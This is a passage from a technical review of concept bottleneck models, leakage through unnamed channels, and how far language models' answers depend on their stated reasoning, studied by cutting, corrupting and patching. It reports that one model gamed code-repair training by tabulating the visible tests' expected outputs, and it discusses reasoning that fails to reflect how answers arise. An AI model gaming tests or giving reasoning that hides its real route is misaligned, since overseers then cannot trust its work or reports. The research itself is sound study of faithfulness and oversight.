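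Espinosa Zarlenga, who counts side channels as a form of leakage, disputes this conclusion. If concepts are missing, an accurate model must get the remaining information from somewhere, so the aim should be to control leakage rather than to eliminate it. Leakage is benign, on this account, if the model's internal values meet two conditions. Let C̄ᵢ be the part that a correction of concept i overwrites, and R everything else that reaches the label predictor:

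- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The rest holds all the information about the label that the input has and the concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | everything else) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other concepts). The part for each concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label error to the training objective, which measures the error after replacing every concept with its true value. The link between the two takes three steps:

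1. After full correction, the label predictor receives C and R. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the label that remains.
2. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
3. Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C). The maximum is I(Y; X | C), because the network computes R from X.

The argument assumes that a correction overwrites only the concept's own part, and it does not cover localization. A network could copy the label itself into the side channel and ignore every concept. Its loss after full correction would be as low as possible even though the corrections had no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this because networks tend to find simple solutions, and using the true concept where it already appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

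An experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the birds without penalizing concept errors, but during training overwrote 22 of its internal values with the true concepts and penalized the resulting label errors. Each of these values came to follow its concept even when it was not overwritten. A value was higher for a photograph with the concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

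With the added loss, the hybrid model with 500 unnamed values also began to gain accuracy as people corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict bottleneck was with every concept corrected. Its concept predictions were nearly as good as the strict model's. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the strict model. Two strict models from different seeds shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

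These weights show that the hybrid uses its concepts much as the strict model does, but not how much of each prediction the concepts account for. Hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values can add up to more than five large ones. The accuracies suggest that the unnamed values matter a great deal, since the hybrid was right and the strict model wrong on at least 25.7% of all the photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a strict bottleneck cannot fully explain its predictions, but this conflates explaining why a bird is a crow and not a raven with explaining why the model predicted a crow. The strict model's concepts cannot explain the bird's species, but they account completely for the prediction, while the hybrid's concepts cannot explain the species or account completely for the prediction. Debot and Marra likewise point out that a model can respond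 well to corrections while much of the information behind its predictions remains in the side channel.

The better choice depends on the user. A birdwatcher who wants accurate identifications and the ability to correct them has good reason to prefer the hybrid. An auditor cannot use the named concepts to rule out that a hiring model used an applicant's gender, because the unnamed values could contain information about gender.

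### Sufficient, localized and still harmful

Even for the birdwatcher, the two conditions guarantee less than they seem to. The example with y = c meets both exactly, yet correcting the predicted concept still causes errors in 10% of cases. Sufficiency holds because nothing else can add information about the label once we know c, so both sides are zero. The other condition holds because the channel alone gives no information about the label, but the channel and the predicted concept together determine it. The predicted concept therefore contributes 1 bit, just as the true concept does.

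Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove a related result for incomplete concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author. Their construction has a named concept c and an unnamed factor u, both fair coin flips, and a label y = c + b·u with b greater than 1. The concept predictor is wrong with probability p. The channel does not store u directly, but records whether u differs from the predicted concept:

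1. The label predictor compares the channel with the predicted concept, which always gives the correct u. When the predicted concept is wrong, the output is off by 1, so the average squared error is p.
2. A person corrects the concept, and the channel stays as it was.
3. In the cases where the prediction had been wrong, comparing the channel with the corrected concept now gives the wrong u. The output is off by b, so the average squared error is b²p.

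With b = 10 and p = 0.1, the error rises from 0.1 to 10. Localization holds exactly, and the shortfall in sufficiency vanishes as p approaches zero. Because b can be arbitrarily large, the harm is unbounded no matter how small the shortfall is.

The harm grows without limit only because the label's scale does. Divided by the variance of y, which is (1 + b²)/4, the harm always stays below 4p, so the relative harm shrinks as sufficiency improves. This objection doesn't apply to the simpler example with y = c, where both conditions hold exactly at any error rate. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the concept scores alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

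### Correcting some concepts and not others

A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will usually check only a few. Correcting only some concepts can make the output worse, even when correcting all of them would help. Suppose a model outputs the first concept minus the second. Both are truly 0, but the model predicts 1 for each, so the errors cancel and the output is correctly 0. Correcting only the first gives −1, and correcting the second as well restores 0.

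The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed covers only the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the label prediction worse:

penalty = max(0, label error after one more correction − label error before it)

The training method draws a random set of concepts to treat as already corrected, then a further concept to correct next. It blocks the penalty from changing the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate. The side channel and the label predictor have to adapt instead.

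In simulations with five named concepts, Verghese and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. As the label depended more on concepts other than these five, full correction did more harm and more of the orders were harmful.

They then trained hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.0198 on average. After the loss for full correction was added to training, correcting them all lowered the label loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss as well lowered this share to 51.4% and reduced the average worst harm along the way by 93%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy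 stayed at about 78% throughout.

Harm was therefore very common but slight without the monotonic loss, and about half of the orders still involved some harm when the loss was used. These figures are all averages over photographs, so a correction that barely changes the average can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that the random orders may also differ from those that people would choose.

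Another approach is to let the side channel change when someone corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the concepts and the unnamed values as a joint normal distribution, whose averages and covariances the network computes for each input. After a correction, the expected unnamed values shift by

Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (corrected concepts − predicted concepts)

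Here Σᵣ꜀ holds the covariances between unnamed values and concepts, and Σ꜀꜀ holds those among the concepts. If a concept has variance 1 and its covariance with an unnamed value is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than competing concept models on several tasks with missing concepts, and that corrections remained effective.

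In the example with y = c, this could work only if the covariance varied with the input. The channel has to fall from 1 to 0 whether the correction raises or lowers the concept, so the covariance must be negative in the first case and positive in the second. The network would have to learn which kind of error it was likely to make.

### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

Language models need a way around any fixed list of concepts, since no list covers everything that people write about. In Steerling-8B, the model of Madsen and colleagues, the list has more than 33,000 named concepts, and the model learns about three times as many unnamed ones. Just before the output layer, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

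h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for the unnamed concepts. The third, ε, is the residual that the first two don't capture. The output layer is linear, so the score for each candidate word is the sum of the three parts' contributions.

As an earlier section explained, this sum is exact whatever the concept parts contain. The division of work between the parts depends on training:

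- A concept error trains the named concepts to match labels for passages of text.
- A reconstruction error trains the unnamed concepts to capture what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts, which leaves less for the residual.
- An independence penalty discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones hold.
- Dropout sets random entries of the residual to zero during training, so the model cannot count on them. The rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in a shorter run that followed.

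Madsen and colleagues also considered removing the residual. All of the output would then have passed through concepts by definition, but they kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much.

They measure each part's share by the size of its contribution to the score:

share of concepts = (|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |ε part|)

For Steerling-8B, the concepts' average share is 0.876 and the residual's is 0.124. The concepts' share includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of the output a person can interpret. Unnamed concepts have their own vectors and activations, but they still let information bypass the named ones. The share is also computed from absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel. If the named concepts contribute 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual 1, the concepts'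 share is 91%, but the total score equals the residual's contribution.

The coverage condition in Madsen and colleagues' definition of inherent interpretability allows for such a residual. Judged by its average share, Steerling-8B would meet a coverage threshold of 0.85 but not one of 0.9. A model qualifies only with respect to a stated kind of explanation and set of interventions, so the definition does not require people to understand the rest of the network, including how it computes which concepts are active.

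Joint training can push extra information into the named concepts, as it can in a bottleneck model. To limit this leakage, in the main run Madsen and colleagues substituted the correct concepts for the predicted ones, always at first and about half the time later. In the shorter run they reduced the substitution rate to zero so that the model would work as it does in use, where no correct labels are available, but this also removed a protection against leakage.

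An exact account of the output did not make the model easy to control. Late in the main run, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the internal state to steer the text toward it. On scales from 0 to 2, the concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they named the concept in the prompt. But text quality was 0.97, compared with 1.59 with the prompt, and roughly a third of the less common concepts did not become active at any steering strength. They attribute both problems to the model never having encountered such additions in training, and they included these additions in the shorter run.

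### Penalizing the residual

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows more directly what happens when designers restrict the residual. It forecasts fine-particle pollution in Beijing from concepts such as a stretch of calm air. A language model proposes the concepts once, along with short programs that label the training data. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", as in a concept embedding model, but these vectors are the same for every input. Only the probability that mixes them can vary, so the vectors cannot carry extra information about the input. A narrow residual carries further information to the forecast, and training penalizes the squares of its values.

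Jiang and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty and compared the error of the full model with its error when it used the concepts alone:

| Penalty weight | Error of full model (µg/m³) | Error with concepts only (µg/m³) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 | 161% |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 15.35 | 15.43 | 0.5% |

With the strongest penalty, the forecasts depend almost entirely on the concepts, and the error is about a fifth higher. Jiang and colleagues describe the model as competitive with the best black-box methods, but their comparison uses the error of 12.71 from the version that relies most on the residual. The version that forecasts from its concepts does clearly worse than three of the black-box methods, which had errors between 12.3 and 12.5.

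Jiang and colleagues also tested the model with the residual switched off. Reversing every concept label raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, which they take as evidence that the model relies on its concepts. It could hardly have relied on anything else, because no other information about the input could reach the forecast. Replacing the predicted probabilities with the true labels was more informative, because it raised the error by half, to 23.3. They explain that the probabilities had come to represent degrees, such as slightly or very cold, which a yes-or-no label cannot. Switching off the residual therefore made the forecasts depend on the concepts, but correcting the concepts could still make the forecasts worse.

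## How much of an answer depends on the stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose someone has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. Asked how many remain, a model might write "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7" and then answer 7. This reasoning resembles the concept scores of a bottleneck model because it is an interpretable step between input and output. But an ordinary language model can bypass the reasoning, because it still has access to the question while it writes its answer.

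### Paths from the question to the answer

A language model generates one token at a time, and at each token its attention heads can draw on every earlier position. Information from the question can therefore reach the answer in several ways:

- Through the words of the reasoning. The model writes "12", and later tokens depend on the text containing 12.
- Directly from the question. The heads attend to "3 boxes of 4 pens", and the layers work out 7 without using the text.
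- Through internal states at the reasoning tokens. The layers compute a vector at the token "12" while attending to the question, so this vector may already encode the final answer, 7, before the text states it.

The last path is easy to overlook because the information passes through the token positions of the reasoning without appearing in its words. In Pearl's terms, only the effect that passes through the words is an indirect effect through the stated reasoning.

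### Why long computations need the text

The architecture limits how much a model can compute without writing. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layer below has computed at the same position and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a generated token that becomes new input. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down.

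Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two points that people can interpret, such as two generated tokens. It counts elementary operations with at most two inputs, and operations that can run in parallel count once. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. The exact definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the bound is

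11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the depth of a single pass, while every generated token allows a whole further pass.

Other architectures depend less on text. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Mamba models and DeltaNet models such as Kimi-K3 also pass on a hidden state, but according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), their bound increases only moderately because a shallow parallel computation could produce the same tokens. Repeating the whole network k times between tokens multiplies the depth by k.

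DiffusionGemma revises its text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can interpret the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

These bounds limit what a network could compute, and a trained network may fall far short of them. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs at least k reasoning tokens to follow a chain of k lookups, unless the network is very wide.

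*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach as the input grows. If someone replaces a model's finished reasoning with text that does not depend on the reasoning's content, such as filler or the question again, the model has only a fixed number of passes. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

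The researchers' main example is working out which of 60 positions an object ends up in after a long series of rotations. The ceiling on this task is no better than guessing, an accuracy of 0.0167. Small transformers that wrote down the position after each rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the reasoning, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Without any reasoning, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively.

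The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 62% of problems with four rotations with reasoning and at most 3% without it. Since a two-layer network can track eight rotations, the theorem does not explain the low score without reasoning, which must reflect how the model was trained. The theorem also doesn't require the text to be readable or truthful.

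The text also mattered on ordinary mathematics problems. Replacing finished reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points across four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the harder AIME 2024. But shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. When it gives its answer, the model apparently needs only to find the sentence that states it. The drop in accuracy with filler therefore shows that the model could not redo the work in one pass, but it does not show which steps led to the answer.

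### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that a reader might expect of stated reasoning. P is the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the reasoning has little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once we know the reasoning, the prompt gives no further information about the answer.
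- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the prompt about the pens adds that a professor guessed 8. If the model calculates 7 in its reasoning but answers 8, the reasoning is incomplete. If the model writes "the answer is 7" in its reasoning but would have answered 7 regardless of what it wrote there, the reasoning is sufficient and complete but not necessary.

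Given the stated reasoning C, the information that the prompt P adds about the answer A cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about A, so I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C). Perfectly sufficient reasoning is therefore always complete, and only necessity needs a separate test. Jia and colleagues are thus not quite right to call the properties logically independent.

To estimate sufficiency, they measure how uncertain a different language model is about the answer when it sees only the reasoning. For the other two properties they use gradients. Let gₜ be the strength with which the answer's loss responds to a small change in the input vector of token t:

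prompt share = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

reasoning share = (sum of gₜ over the reasoning) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

A low prompt share indicates that the stated reasoning is complete, and a high reasoning share indicates that it is necessary. Another test blocks attention from the answer to the prompt or to the reasoning and measures how much the answer's probabilities change.

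They checked these measures on graduate-level science questions with an added hint, using cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored better on the uncertainty and gradient measures, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B scored better on the attention-blocking measure of necessity.

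This is weak validation, because a meaningless measure would rank two models correctly half the time, and acknowledging a hint is different from depending on the text. The reasoning share can also rise just because longer reasoning adds more terms to the sum. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt can still let the prompt influence the answer, because the vectors at the reasoning tokens hold information from the prompt.

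Jia and colleagues also tried to make answers depend more on the stated reasoning during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They kept the rewards the same and tested four changes to how the network's weights are updated. The one that worked most consistently, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. Two others weaken the connection from the answer to the prompt, one by blocking attention and the other by blocking only the gradient through that attention. The fourth, FACT, perturbs the model's internal vectors for the prompt.

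- In arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught Gemma 3 1B to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four methods made the reasoning mention the hint more often. After ordinary training, changing the hint in the prompt affected the answer more than changing it in the reasoning. CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods removed or reversed this difference.
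- In code repair, Gemma 3 4B learned to pass the visible tests by listing their expected outputs in a table, whichever method the researchers used. Only about 32% of its solutions passed hidden tests. Ordinary training almost never put the table in the reasoning, while every method except gradient blocking often did. The 12B model showed the same pattern.
- Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics without hints, and the researchers added wrong hints afterwards. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy and followed the hints about equally often. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it.

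The code results show that reasoning can score well on sufficiency without explaining much. If the model writes the table in its reasoning and copies it into the answer, the reasoning predicts the answer almost perfectly. A reader can then see the cheating, which is useful, but can't learn from the text why the model cheated.

Reasoning can also be necessary and still mislead about which steps matter. A model may write that step 3 follows from step 1 when its prediction of step 3 depended mostly on step 2. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, draw a graph of which steps support which. They measure what share of the information the model takes from earlier steps comes from steps that the graph does not show as supporting the current one. A larger share went with greater uncertainty about the answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer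 was right. Because they hold the question fixed, their measure cannot detect a model that answers directly from the question.

### Cutting, corrupting and patching

Most experiments on necessity follow Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cut reasoning short or corrupted it and recorded what happened to the answer. Researchers later added tests that leave the words alone and replace internal states, a technique called activation patching. Each test can leave the answer unchanged for more than one reason:

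| Test | What the researcher changes | What an unchanged answer can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answering early | The model must answer after only part of its reasoning | The model did not need the rest, or did not need any of it |
| Corrupting a step | One step now contains an error | The model ignored the step, corrected it, or relied on other steps |
| Patching | The vectors at the reasoning tokens come from another run | The information took another path, or later tokens had already absorbed it |

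If researchers show a model its corrupted reasoning and ask for the answer in a new message, the model can work out the answer again from the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore cut the text right after the corrupted step and made the model continue from there.

### Dependence and difficulty

Jia and Mu used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in several steps. The table gives the share of corrupted texts that led to a wrong answer:

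| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's original accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors spread more where the model was less accurate. The best evidence comes from MMLU, where all 29 subjects had the same question format and types of error. The rate at which errors spread ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

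The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample that two people checked, the rate was 24% instead of 44%, compared with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The order of the three benchmarks stays the same, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is smaller than in the table.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. Their own comparison of two arithmetic tasks makes this hard to accept:

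| Error inserted (Gemma-2-9B) | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On multi-step arithmetic, a wrong number misled the model more than three times as often as a false statement. False statements misled it less often there than on MMLU, although multi-step arithmetic ranks as the hardest category in the analysis. How often an error misleads the model clearly depends on both the difficulty of the task and whether the error enters the calculation.

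A model that recovers from one bad step may still depend on its stated reasoning. If the text says "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 8", the model can correct the 8 using the 12. The error rates therefore understate how much the answer depends on the text as a whole. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose training as a reasoning model probably encouraged it to check its steps.

### Editing words or patching states

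Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two tests on the same problems. Each prompt listed facts about invented names, such as who is related to whom, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six of them, stating each intermediate name. For every step, the researchers prepared a variant in which the step gave a different name and led to a different, known final answer. They then either edited the name in the text or patched in the vectors from the variant, and counted how often the model gave exactly the predicted answer:

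| Model | Patching the step | Editing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 67.6% |

In the larger model, patching random positions produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, and patching the original fact in the prompt produced it 83% of the time. The stated steps therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect this method could detect.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. Editing could also show more dependence than patching because patching misses some of it. A patch at one layer leaves the original word in the text, so the layers below can still pass information about it to later tokens, whereas an edit replaces the word at every layer.

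As the chain grew from two lookups to six, the patching score of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% to 29.7%, while that of Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The fall may reflect a lack of skill as well as less dependence on the text. The lookup test counts only the one predicted answer, and to reach it the model has to complete the remaining lookups correctly from the altered name, which a weak model often fails to do. With six lookups, even editing the text made Qwen3-1.7B give the predicted answer less than half of the time. The scoring may also explain why the fall seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found more dependence on harder tasks but counted any wrong answer.

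Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to give each layer a score. Let d be the drop in the log probability of a reference answer when states from a prompt without reasoning replace those at the reasoning tokens. Let r be the average drop from the same replacement at an equal number of random other tokens. Then

mediation index = max(0, d − r) / (d + r)

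bypass score = 1 − mediation index

If d is 3 and r is 1, both scores are 0.5. The index is set to zero when the sum of the two drops is tiny. Above that threshold it depends only on their ratio, so drops of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5, even though the reasoning then hardly affects the answer.

On 20 grade-school mathematics problems, the average index ranged from zero for five problems (a bypass score of 1) to 0.868 for one problem (a bypass score of 0.132). On ten questions about common misconceptions, it never exceeded 0.01. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the index averaged 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large with no special training for reasoning.

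These scores are weak evidence about how much an answer depends on stated reasoning. The prompts about misconceptions contained the phrase "Let's think step by step" but no reasoning that could mediate the answer. In the yes-or-no questions, the facts and hints supplied with the dataset served as the reasoning. The mathematics cases also used reasoning from the dataset, and the model was DialoGPT-large, a chatbot from 2019. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that an index near zero does not necessarily mean the model bypassed the reasoning completely, since it may have moved the information to other positions in earlier layers.

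Qwen3-4B's results varied greatly with the task and test. Its average mediation index on the yes-or-no questions was 0.0000. In the lookup problems, the model wrote the steps itself and each later step built on the one before, and patching those steps changed the answer as predicted 76.9% of the time. A bypass score therefore describes a model on a particular task with a particular prompt, and is only weak evidence about the model in general.

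Patching can also add reasoning states to a run that has none. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems. Inserting the output of one attention head had no meaningful effect. Inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads together moved the model toward the output it gave after reasoning, while inserting random values did not. The states at reasoning tokens therefore contain information, spread over many heads, that helps produce the answer. The experiment does not show whether that information came from the words of the reasoning or from the question.

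### Early commitment to an answer

Some of the stated reasoning may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. For gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the boundary usually marks a jump in confidence, although the definition would pick out a sentence even if confidence rose gradually.

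The study included only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning and on which reasoning raised its confidence considerably. Gemma 4 26B typically committed to an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The reasoning after that point often still contained expressions of doubt and checks, but the answer the model gave when forced to stop reasoning and respond rarely changed.

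As a further test, the researchers altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 problems:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favors the text after the boundary, because the researchers left the earlier reasoning intact in that condition but removed everything after the boundary in the other. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' phrase "little to no impact" is too strong.

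They also trained a small classifier to detect commitment from the model's internal states and stop the reasoning there. The largest median saving for any model and dataset was 55% of the reasoning tokens, and they describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. Results for gpt-oss-20b show a trade-off. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

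A model can commit to an answer early and still depend strongly on its written reasoning. When He and colleagues kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. The kept part already contained an answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. So a model may reach its answer by writing, state it, and then write many more tokens checking it. Cutting those checks would leave the answer unchanged, even though the model reached it through the earlier text.

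### Checklists, queries and program traces

Some applications ask the model for a structured intermediate result instead of free text, partly so that a person can correct it. A teacher might change one item on a grading checklist and expect the grade to change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this with 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer, so that every edit implies exactly one right response. Their largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the implied answer this often:

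| Task and intermediate structure | Before an edit | After an edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers; checklist | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims; answers to sub-questions | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| Checking statements about a table; query | 66% | 77% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output; step-by-step trace | 74% | 17% | 16% |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the first and last columns, which makes the grading task look worse than it is. The model followed the checklist equally often before and after the edit, and two independent tries that each succeed 83% of the time would both succeed only 69% of the time. Ordinary mistakes can therefore explain the entire gap in the grading task, but they cannot explain the drop in agreement from 74% to 17% for programs.

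The program remained in the prompt, so the model could compute the output from the code and ignore the edited trace. Larger Qwen models generally did this more, presumably because they are better at running code internally. But a grade is a weighted sum of checklist items, so it is hard to compute without the checklist. An answer that agrees with the trace or checklist before any edit is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

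Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Selection may partly explain this, because researchers could test corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and models tend to make mistakes on harder cases.

When the model instead passed the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. But with the tool, the model only has to copy the structure and has no opportunity to bypass it. The small gap shows that the system is easier to control, but gives little evidence of how the model would have reached the answer on its own.

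Telling the model to trust an edited structure had inconsistent effects. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed the edits increased how often it succeeded both before and after an edit in grading, from 52% to 73%, but not in checking claims, where the rate stayed at about 30%.

### The models behind the results

All of these experiments used models with public weights, and most of the models had fewer than 35 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-235B, dates from 2025, and Somov and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning mode. The most capable reasoning models in the group, such as gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-32B, are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers cannot patch the internal states of closed models and usually cannot edit their reasoning.

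A more capable model should depend less on its written reasoning for any given task. The largest model that He and colleagues tested solved a third of MATH-500 without its reasoning, while the lowest result was 13%. But erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy about as much for the larger models as for the smaller ones, because the larger models also solved more problems with their reasoning intact. Problems that a 9-billion-parameter model can solve only by reasoning in text may be easy enough for a leading model to solve in a single pass. The limit on serial depth still applies to longer problems, unless the model has a hidden way to carry a computation from one token to the next.

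## Forcing the answer through the reasoning text, and what the text then says

To stop a language model from bypassing its stated reasoning, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take the question away before it answers. Their model has to answer from its written reasoning alone, much as a bottleneck model has to predict a species from its concept scores. ("Markovian" means that what comes next depends only on the current state, which here is the text.)

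### Training without the question

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed number of tokens. The limit was 100 for grade-school mathematics and between 50 and 150 for the other question sets.
2. The same model starts again with only this text. It has neither the question nor the internal states it computed while reading it.
3. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, which determines the reward.

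The reward compares the model with a frozen copy of its original version, which writes its own reasoning about the same question:

reward = ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | frozen copy's reasoning)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 given the new reasoning and 0.2 given the frozen copy's, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model writes several texts for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training also directly teaches the model to predict the answer from them. The frozen copy's term in the reward is the same for every text about a question, so it cancels when the method subtracts the average. The term lets the reward measure progress over the frozen copy but doesn't affect what the model learns.

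The frozen copy influences training through a penalty added to the loss. The penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the frozen copy's, measured while the model writes. This keeps the text close to the ordinary language the original model would write.

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with a version that could still see the question when answering:

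| Task | Before training | Question removed | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The average cost of removing the question was 3.6 points, but nearly all of it came from GSM8K and MMLU.

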